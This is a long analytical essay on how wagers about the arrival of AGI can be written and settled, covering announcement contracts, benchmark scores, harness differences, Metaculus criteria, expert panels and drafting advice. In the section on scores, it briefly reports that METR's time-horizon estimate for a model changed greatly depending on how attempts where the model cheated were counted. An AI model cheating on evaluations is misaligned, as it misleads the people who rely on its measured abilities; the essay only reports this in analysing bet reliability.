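An announcement contract has almost no proxy gap as a bet on what OpenAI will say, but it does have one when people use it to bet on AGI. If the sceptic who gives AGI a 1 in 5,000 chance accepts Polymarket's June price of 12 cents as the chance of an announcement, nearly all of that 12% is the chance of a false yes. The sceptic's fair odds against a yes are then only about 7 to 1.

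The gap is wider if any company can settle the bet. If each of 20 companies has an independent 3% chance of falsely claiming AGI before the deadline, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{20} \approx 46\%$$

A start-up with a couple of press profiles and little reputation to lose could announce that it has achieved AGI. On Solflare, "yes" is priced at 73 cents for such an announcement by any company before 2031. A sceptic who believed that price should take the believer's side of an even-odds bet on an announcement, even if they thought AGI itself was almost impossible.

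Stricter wording solves only part of this problem. Kalshi's exclusions make Brockman's remarks fairly easy to rule on and would stop many vague boasts from counting. But a company could still make a false claim in the approved words, and the exclusions create a new way to reach a wrong verdict of no, because a laboratory with a real AGI might call it "superintelligence" or "an AGI-level system", or keep it secret. OpenAI's chief executive already seems to dislike the term "AGI".

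Polymarket's title at least makes clear that traders are betting on an announcement. Kalshi's contract titles, as Solflare gives them, are about when a company will "achieve" AGI, and only the rules underneath state that a press release is enough. Someone who reads the title and sees 73% could easily mistake that figure for the chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030.

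## Can measured tests settle it?

Two bettors can name a test, a score and a deadline instead of waiting for a company to claim AGI. The adjudicator then only has to look up the result, so a sceptic who worries about lenient judges or boastful executives has good reason to like such a bet. On Polymarket, traders disputed contracts with a mechanical source far less often than those with no identifiable source. Adjudicators might misread a published number as rarely as 0.02% to 0.2% of the time.

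A system can pass the test without being AGI, and even a careful adjudicator will then pay the wrong side. The published score may also be wrong, or two different scores may be published.

### Reliability and validity

People who design psychological tests distinguish reliability from validity. A bet's rule is reliable if two adjudicators with the same facts would reach the same verdict, and valid if meeting it means that AGI has arrived. The rule "AGI has arrived once Nvidia is worth $10 trillion" would be very reliable but not valid, because Nvidia could reach that value without AGI.

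Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had the same problem. Spectators could agree on his answers, but he was reacting to nonverbal cues. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* uses him as an example of a false positive in intelligence testing. It also describes false negatives, where a test taker can look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar or it has trouble perceiving the questions.

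Both kinds of fault contribute to the false yes rate. Let $g$ be the probability that some system passes the test before the deadline although AGI has not arrived, and let $m$ be the chance that the adjudicator misreads the result, in either direction. Then

$$\alpha = g(1-m) + (1-g)m$$

Take a judge who simply decides whether AGI exists, with a false yes rate of 5.5%, the middle of the range estimated from Polymarket's disputes. Now replace the judge with a test. Suppose the chance of misreading the result is only 0.1%, but there is a 15% chance that a system short of AGI passes:

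$$\alpha = 0.15 \times 0.999 + 0.85 \times 0.001 \approx 15.1\%$$

The adjudicator now hardly ever makes a mistake, yet the false yes rate has nearly tripled. The longest odds a sceptic can safely offer were about 17 to 1 and are now less than 6 to 1. The test is better than this judge only if $g$ is below about 5.4%.

Bettors can lower $g$ by requiring several tests at once, but this raises the false no rate, β. Suppose a system short of AGI has a 50% chance of passing each of four tests by the deadline, while a real AGI has a 90% chance rather than 100%, because someone still has to run the test and publish the result. If the tests were independent, the weaker system would pass all four only 6% of the time, but the real AGI would fail at least one 34% of the time. A strong model tends to do well on all four, so $g$ would be higher than 6% and β lower than 34%.

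Nobody can look up $g$. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, and finds that none is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, it had to use evidence from earlier GPT models. The results it quotes from OpenAI's own report on Astra range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. A bet with a 70% threshold could therefore be won or lost depending on the benchmark.

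Which model is best depends on the measure. Astra set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, but the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), put it five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers only a very specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

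### Metaculus' two questions

The best-known attempt to define AGI by tests is a pair of Metaculus questions, each of which requires one system to pass four tests. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 and can run until 2200. An early copy of this question is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus). Someone who agreed in 2020 to follow Metaculus on "AGI" would now have a bet on what Metaculus calls "weakly general" AI.

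| Question | Criterion | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Outdated: the prize no longer runs |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | Almost certainly met, apart from an early limit on training data |
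| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Disputed |
| First general AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Unmeasured |
| First general AI | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions | Not demonstrated |
| First general AI | Average 90% across the subjects of MMLU | Very probably met |
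| First general AI | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, with one attempt each | Apparently unmeasured for the newest models |

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, dropped its panel of judges in 2019 and seems to have ended after that. The Metaculus criterion still applies because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize. The site's administrators have taken this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, but they must decide which tests are similar enough. IEEE Spectrum reports that people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in five-minute chats. An administrator could accept that as a pass or reject it because the chats were too short.

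A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), did depend on the medal itself, and it resolved as "Ambiguous". A bet tied to that question would presumably have been void, even if some chatbot could have won the medal easily.

The SAT criterion originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than that, and outsiders can't count the exams. Later copies of the question omit the limit. Without it, the criterion is trivial for a system that can solve FrontierMath problems.

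*Montezuma's Revenge* is harder to judge. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader wrote that AI had met everything except the Turing test and the requirement for a unified system. Another replied that nobody had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required degree. Astra's success with new games on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it could learn this one, but the ARC games are turn-based, while the Atari game needs quick timing. Walkthroughs are also easy to find online, so a model that finished the game might be recalling them instead of learning to play.

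The harder question has changed too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces an older version, which required an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. The copy saved by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* in March 2026 drops the per-subject minimum but keeps the average. A model that averaged 91% but got 70% in one subject would fail the older MMLU requirement and pass the newer one. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, so the latest models have very likely passed 90%.

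The robotics requirement is probably the furthest from being met. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot to test whether the models' strengths carry over to physical tasks at all. That is a much more basic question than whether one of them can build a model car.

A commercial chatbot could fail the two-hour Turing test for a reason unrelated to intelligence, because a judge could unmask it by asking for something its maker's rules forbid. Anyone could run the APPS problems, but hardly anyone now has a reason to. The Astra results that AGI Society quotes include newer tests of coding and computer use but not APPS.

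Even these questions don't rely entirely on tests. The older version of the harder question can be settled in any of three ways: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses. A company's announcement could therefore settle it as a yes without any published test results. One "unified" system must also pass all four tests. It should, for example, be able to describe its progress while assembling the car. Someone has to decide whether a language model attached to separate robot software is one system or two.

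In autumn 2026 Metaculus still listed both questions as open, with median dates of 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. It also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. If people can't agree on when the easier question's criteria were met, that interval has no starting date, and a bet on its length can't be settled either.

A Manifold user has tried to estimate the proxy gap directly by setting up a market. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves yes if the system that settles the harder Metaculus question isn't general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The price was 76%, but only seven people had traded, so it reflects little more than a few opinions. It also estimates the share of yes verdicts that would be wrong, which could be much higher than α. And a human judge still has to decide whether the test was valid.

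### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage's 10 to 1 bet leaves more to human judgement. A panel they both accept will decide whether AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The panel has "broad discretion" and may take months to decide.

| Task | What still needs a judge |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarize it without spoilers | Whether the AI understood the characters and knew when to laugh |
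| Answer questions about a new novel | Whether the answers go beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Whether they are engaging |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | What counts as mastering the basics |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | Whether they are cogent and persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | How hard to look for bugs |
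| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Nearly everything |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Nearly everything |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Nearly everything |
| Translate mathematical proofs into a form software can verify | Whether the formal statement matches the original theorem |

Only the task about proofs has a numerical pass mark. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, the bettors proposed testing an AI on 20 papers from different fields and requiring success on all 20. The coding task is less objective than it sounds, because nobody can prove that a long program has no bugs. The creator of Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called the original condition "silly" and "untestable" and substituted his own. His question is easier to settle, but a trader who buys yes on it isn't betting on Marcus's claim.

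Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three, and two if it fails one of the other seven. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. If AGI means a system as capable as an ordinary educated adult, this bet has a high β. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not agree that only seven would show its absence.

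The bettors did reduce one cause of a false no. A task counts if it is technically feasible for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. This makes the rule more valid, because the sceptic can't win just because a task has no commercial use. But it also makes the rule less reliable, because the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done, and two panels could easily make different estimates.

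A recent claim shows how much the judges may have to decide. According to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. If the proof holds up under independent review, the judges would have to decide whether a piece of mathematics is a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery and how much people helped. The bet also excludes success by ten completely separate systems, so they would have to consider how many tasks any one system could do.

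In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Marcus has money and reputation at stake, and the panel hasn't ruled. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on a related question gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030. The later deadline explains some of that difference, but the bet's requirement of at least one prize-worthy achievement probably explains more.

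### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 gives an AI a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, and the AI must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

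ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Those runs used different amounts of reasoning effort, but with both at maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. On the Standard harness, Astra's score fell to 17.5% when effort was set to "low".

Suppose a sceptic staked $10,000 against $100 that no AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, and the terms didn't name a harness. If nothing else reaches 85%, the Standard score wins the sceptic $100 and the Provider Adapter score loses the sceptic $10,000. Both scores are genuine and ARC Prize published them together. If the adjudicator is equally likely to use either, the sceptic's expected result is

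$$0.5 \times \$100 - 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = -\$4{,}950$$

To break even, the sceptic would have to be about 99% sure that the adjudicator would choose the Standard score.

Both choices have decent arguments behind them. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. A believer could reply that the people who took the test kept their ordinary memories between moves, so an AI should be allowed its own memory system. Neither argument makes a score of 99.9% proof of AGI. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's score is proof, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

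Outsiders can build harnesses too. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of language models on ARC-AGI-3 without extra help, and the harnesses proposed to improve it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. A result like that comes from the model and its tools together, so it would probably count for a bet on "any AI system" but might not for a bet on "any model".

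How testers count cheating can change a score even more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. A bet on whether AI could do a 40-hour task would resolve no on the lowest figure and yes on the other two. Most people who made such a bet would have meant a task done without cheating, but they might not have thought to write that into the terms.

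### Faulty, leaked and discontinued tests

A test can also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, and the believer would lose a bet with an 85% threshold.

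Epoch AI, a research group, published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier after that correction. Anyone who had bet on a FrontierMath score before the correction without specifying a version had to work out whether the old or the new problems counted.

Leaks push the error the other way. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions unaided but has already seen 30% of them with their answers. It will score

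$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 72\%$$

and pass a 70% threshold that it should have missed by ten points. The adjudicator can read the score perfectly and still produce a false yes.

A company can train for a test without having the actual questions. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an argument by François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. When a type of mistake becomes widely known, he says, companies train their models to avoid it, but a slightly reworded prompt can still bring it back. If he is right, $g$ rises as a test becomes famous, because companies have more reason to practise for it. This is awkward for long bets, since the tests bettors have heard of are the ones companies are most likely to practise for.

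### Employment and output

Economic statistics avoid some of these problems. No company can train a model on next year's employment figures, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. To pass the Nilsson Employment Test, one of the older proposals on AGI Society's list, machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. For bettors who mean something like this by AGI, a fall in employment is much closer to what they are betting on than a score on a set of games.

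But employment also falls for reasons other than AGI. The share of American adults with jobs has been around 60% in recent years, and the pandemic pushed it down to about 51% in April 2020. A bet that counted any share below 52% as the arrival of AGI would have paid the person who bet on AGI that spring.

The larger problem is delay, because firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, and laws or customers may keep people in jobs that a machine could do. Metaculus asks what share of Americans will be employed five years after AGI. The median forecast is 39.7%, but forecasters put a 25% chance on it being above 55.6%. By their estimates, a bet with the 52% threshold would have at least a one in four chance of resolving as "no" five years after AGI had arrived. They also put a 25% chance on world economic growth being below 3.4% a year by then, a rate close to normal. Only 28 people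 had forecast employment and 35 had forecast growth, so these are rough guesses.

A believer who bets on employment therefore needs a deadline several years after the date by which they expect AGI to arrive. A bet on AGI by 2030 might not pay out until 2035 or later, and a recession in those extra years could produce a false yes.

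## Can a judge or a panel of experts settle it?

A judge, unlike a test score, can refuse a yes when a system meets the letter of the terms but is plainly not what the bettors meant. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a bet that a computer would pass such a test by 2029, so he had a motive to welcome the news. But according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and predicted a long period of dubious claims. The contest had not followed the rules of his bet, so he gave up little by being honest, but a bettor with looser terms could have demanded payment.

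The same freedom lets a judge rule that AGI hasn't arrived when it has. How often either mistake happens depends on the judge.

### One judge

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has made a bet in the form of a loan. His opponent paid him $1,000, and he will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. The AI researcher Ramana Kumar will decide whether there is "convincing evidence" of an operational AGI. The opponent suggested some guidelines for him, under which an AGI should:

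- equal or beat any human in virtually all relevant fields, at least in theory, so that a missing robot arm need not disqualify it
- turn vague instructions into definite tasks by itself, and solve them if a human could
- solve hard, open mathematical problems unlike any in its training data
- stand up to hostile questioning, of the sort Gary Marcus goes in for, at least as well as people do
- match or beat humans at reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise

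The opponent expected AI to beat people soon at clearly defined tasks with plenty of data, and these guidelines are mainly meant to stop such a system from counting as AGI. He also called the list, which only Kumar may change, incomplete and a "moving goalpost".

Requiring convincing evidence favours the sceptic. If a laboratory has built AGI and kept it secret, Kumar should still say no.

As in the earlier example of a loan, the sceptic breaks even if a yes verdict has a 9.1% chance. Suppose Kumar's false yes rate is 5% and his false no rate is 10%, both figures chosen for illustration. Solving the earlier formula for the probability of AGI gives

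$$p = \frac{0.091 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05 - 0.10} \approx 4.8\%$$

The sceptic should therefore take this bet only if he thinks the chance of AGI is below 4.8%, about half the chance the odds imply.

Even these short terms are ambiguous. The outcome depends on what Kumar thinks on "6/7/2030", which is 7 June to an American and 6 July to most other people. If a laboratory released an undoubted AGI on 20 June, Kokotajlo would owe $1,100 on one reading and nothing on the other. A sensible judge could quickly settle this by asking both men what they meant, which is another advantage of having a judge.

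### Three judges and a chat window

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the winner's charity. Kapor argued that much human knowledge comes from having a body and living a life, so a machine that learned from books could not fool a smart judge. Kurzweil argued that a machine would need fully human intelligence to pass a properly designed test, and that no set of tricks would be enough. If he is right, the test has hardly any proxy gap.

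*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the procedure. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three foils for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges then label every candidate human or machine, and rank the four from least human (1) to most human (4). The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank is no lower than the median ranks of at least two foils.

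The ranking protects the bet from a biased judge. The computer scientist Shieber points out that someone could game the test if a judge could simply declare whether a machine had behaved like a human, and that a forced choice prevents this. Under Kurzweil and Kapor's rules, a judge who wanted Kapor to win could label all four candidates "machine", but would still have to rank them without knowing which one is the computer.

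This protection makes the test hard to pass even for a perfect imitation of a human. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart at all and rank them at random. If the computer's median rank is 3 or 4, it always meets the ranking condition. If its median is 1, which has a probability of 10/64, it always fails. If its median is 2 (probability 22/64), it fails in 18 cases out of 22. So its chance of meeting the condition is

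$$1 - \left(\frac{10}{64} + \frac{22}{64}\times\frac{18}{22}\right) = \frac{36}{64} \approx 56\%$$

A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, our perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of meeting the ranking condition in at least one of three trials and an 18% chance of meeting it in all three. The committee can set the required number when it writes the detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, hold two of its three seats, so if those two members disagree, the third may decide who wins.

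The bet still had no verdict in April 2026. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models passed as human in chats of five or fifteen minutes, but the bet's two hours give a judge far more time to find a weakness. On the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only on the Long Now Foundation's announcement, stood at 60% in July 2025.

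A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* noted that a machine must lie about being human for hours to pass, and he thought no company would train one to lie that well. Kurzweil would then lose under the rules as written, however intelligent the machines were. Another trader remembered someone arguing that Kapor would be ignoring the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because an AI was too obviously clever to be human. The bettors can avoid this result by changing rules that turn out to be unfair or contrary to Turing's purpose, or one of them can concede. Under the rules of Long Bets, the matter is closed if both bettors are alive and agree on who won.

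### A vote of several hundred people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) treats AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. They are to look for a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

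- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree on this before 2100. Assuming they would, the median forecast date for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039.

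Anyone who borrows this rule for a bet has to settle some details first. A footnote in the institute's post describes a system that beats the *top* human performance on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. It is also unclear whether "panellists" includes the roughly 1,400 members of the public who take the survey alongside the experts and forecasters, and who could outvote the experts if everyone votes.

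A forecast of what a panel will say also differs from a forecast of what will happen. In 2025 the institute asked experts what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a probability. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed the wording after critics objected. The critics had a point, because someone certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid progress" should put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

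### Today's experts would reach opposite verdicts

A 2026 dispute in *Nature* shows how much the verdict depends on who judges. In February, Chen and colleagues argued that current language models have human-level intelligence. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus published a short reply denying it. All of them know the subject, and they disagree mainly about what a model's performance can prove.

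Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that no "bright line" test exists and that we judge other people's intelligence by their behavior, not by looking inside their heads. They want to judge machines the same way. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into tiers, from ordinary conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading models have reached every tier except revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make either.

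Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply, in a longer version of their piece, that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. They also cite a comparison of how people and language models rated news sources. The ratings often matched, but only the people became less confident when the evidence was thin. Their economic evidence is weaker for a bet settled today, because much of it dates from 2023 to 2025 and the models have improved since.

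Better models could win over a judge who cares about performance, but not every judge does. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a big enough table of stored answers could respond perfectly without any intelligence. When another reader asked whether a machine's results could be good enough for him to call it intelligent on that basis alone, he said no. If Maudlin were the judge, a believer could point to a machine that did every office job and still lose. At the other extreme, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* claimed in 2023 that the models of the day had achieved generality, so a judge who agreed would have ruled for the believer three years ago.

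Experts also disagree about the future of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and found that each made up about half. A forecast is different from a verdict, but bettors who pick an expert as judge without asking about the expert's views are also taking a large gamble on what those views are.

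Suppose the bettors mean something more demanding than today's systems, and choose a judge at random from a group in which 20% think AGI is already here. Those judges will certainly say yes. If the others have a false yes rate of 2%, the overall rate is

$$\alpha = 0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.02 = 21.6\%$$

At that rate, nobody can safely offer odds longer than about 3.6 to 1 against AGI. If the bettors ask each candidate judge whether current systems count and reject those who say yes, α falls to 2% and the limit rises to 49 to 1. A believer should instead ask what evidence would persuade each candidate that AGI has arrived, and reject anyone who can't think of any.

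### How much do extra judges help?

Suppose three judges each have a false yes rate of 5% and a false no rate of 10%, and make their mistakes independently. A majority wrongly says yes if exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

The table compares this with other voting rules. The last column gives the longest odds someone could safely offer, even if they were certain that AGI is impossible.

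| Votes needed for a yes | False yes rate | False no rate | Longest safe odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, sitting alone | 5% | 10% | 19 to 1 |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% | 6 to 1 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 137 to 1 |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% | about 8,000 to 1 |

The sceptic at 1,000 to 1 needed a false yes rate no higher than about 0.08%, which a unanimous panel achieves but a majority vote doesn't. But unanimity is a bad rule for a bet at even odds. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, the chance of a unanimous yes is only 36.5%, because a single judge can block a correct yes. The chance of a majority yes is 49%, which is close to fair.

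These figures depend on the judges making separate mistakes, and judges of AGI often won't. They may all believe the same misleading demonstration, or all read "operational" in a way the bettors never intended. Let $s$ be the chance of a misreading that all three share, and suppose that otherwise their errors are independent, as before. For a unanimous panel with $s$ at 1%,

$$\alpha = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000125 \approx 1.01\%$$

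The longest safe odds are then 98 to 1, down from about 8,000 to 1. Ninety-seven more judges would barely change that, since the shared misreading alone adds a 1% chance of a wrong verdict. AI adjudicators also share errors, because they tend to fail on the same questions, and so do token holders, who lose money if they vote against the majority. Human judges can avoid some shared errors if they come from different fields and write down their verdicts before they talk to one another.

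In a panel of several hundred, members' independent mistakes almost entirely cancel out, so the verdict depends on what most members believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's rule then works like an opinion poll with a cut-off. If support for "AGI exists" is close to 50%, a single impressive product launch could decide the bet.

### Interests, changing standards and absent judges

Bettors often want to pick one judge each and add a neutral third. If the two chosen judges always back their own sides, the neutral judge decides every case, and the false yes rate is his 5% instead of 0.7%. Both sides feel represented, but the verdict is hardly more accurate. An expert with a related stake of his own is also a poor choice. Marcus knows the field well, but a yes from him in somebody else's bet could embarrass him in his own bet with Brundage. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem in mind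 when they assigned an independent panel to check any declaration of AGI.

An honest judge's standards can still change over the years. Kumar is explicitly allowed to drop requirements that turn out not to matter and add others that do. If he becomes harder to impress as AI improves, Kokotajlo could owe $1,100 in 2030 even if a system exists that both men would have called AGI when they made the bet.

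The two panels limit this by fixing the human standard. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so lawyers who work twice as fast with AI's help don't raise the standard that AI has to beat. Kurzweil and Kapor likewise require humans without technological enhancement, as people were in 2001. But such a standard gets harder to apply as it ages, and by 2050 few panellists will remember how good a lawyer was in 2025.

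A judge may also die, fall ill or lose interest. If a judge has a 3% chance each year of becoming unavailable, the chance of losing that judge within eight years is about 22%. For a panel that needs all three of its original members, the chance of losing at least one in that time is about 52%. Kurzweil and Kapor, who will be 81 and 79 at the end of 2029, planned for this. If either of them can't serve on the committee or name someone who will, the Long Now Foundation appoints a person who best represents his views.

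Kokotajlo's bet has no named substitute for Kumar. Its terms only require the parties to renegotiate in good faith if something unforeseen happens. This is a greater risk for his opponent, because Kokotajlo already has the $1,000 and would keep it if Kumar dropped out and the two men couldn't agree on a replacement.

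## How should the terms be written?

Kokotajlo and his opponent wrote a date that Americans and Europeans read differently, and they named a judge but no substitute. One more sentence for each would have fixed these problems. Many faults in AGI bets are similarly easy to prevent before anyone signs but hard to resolve afterwards. Drafting takes eight steps, and setting the odds comes last because they depend on all the other terms.

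### Steps 1 and 2: the event and the rule

The parties should first write down, in a sentence or two, what they mean by AGI and why they are betting. "A system that a firm could use in place of any remote office worker" would be enough of a definition. This exposes any disagreement while both can still decline the bet, and it helps the adjudicator when the criteria don't settle the bet. Platforms give such statements different weight. According to Polymarket Guide, the oracle considers a market's spirit and intent, especially at the time of its creation, although the written criteria come first. Metaculus relies almost entirely on the criteria and treats the background text as information. A loser can quote a stated purpose to dispute a clear rule, so the terms should specify when the purpose applies.

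The next term to write is the rule, which can be an announcement, a test, a judge or some combination. This choice determines most of the proxy gap. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* offer a check for ambiguity, named after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitely whether the event met the criteria. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "AGI" means. "Will ARC Prize publish a score of 85%?" comes much closer to passing, but may have little to do with AGI. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that Metaculus questions can have a fairly clear common-sense answer and still resolve the other way on a technicality.

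### Steps 3 to 5: the evidence and the people

If the rule uses a test, the terms need to state the test's version, the harness, the pass mark and the source of the result. Otherwise the adjudicator may have to choose between two genuine scores, such as Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Barnett and Besiroglu accepted benchmark results only from a public document, and excluded any where the testers had broken the benchmark's original rules. Marcus and Brundage's revised mathematics task covers only proofs that someone could trace back to existing formal libraries by reading at most N extra pages, but N is still "TBA".

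A public source also seems to reduce disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that contracts with a freely accessible source had 44% lower odds of a dispute than those with no identifiable source. Contracts with a paywalled or restricted source had 82% lower odds, though perhaps only because fewer traders could check the source. However, if the terms require public evidence, the bet will resolve to no even if someone has built AGI in secret.

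The terms should give separate dates for when the system must exist, when the evidence must be public and when the adjudicator must rule. If one date covers all three, late evidence can cause a false no. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the bet resolves yes as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, but it can resolve no only after the first estimate for the final quarter of 2033, which the bettors expect in early 2034. Allowing this extra time delays payment. The terms should also spell out months and name a time zone.

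The fourth step is to name an adjudicator and a substitute. If the parties wait for a dispute before choosing, each will know which candidates agree with them. The growth bettors took that risk when they put off choosing their arbiter. Barnett and Besiroglu planned to settle any dispute about their dishwashing robot by emailing the first author of the relevant paper or video and asking whether the robot qualified. The author would know the robot well but would also have a reason to say yes. Finding two suitable people takes effort, and they may want a fee.

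The terms should state whether each bettor thinks any current system is AGI. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already introduced one, which the question's author didn't know, and the question resolved as ambiguous. A bet on AGI's arrival has the same problem as long as some experts think AGI is already here.

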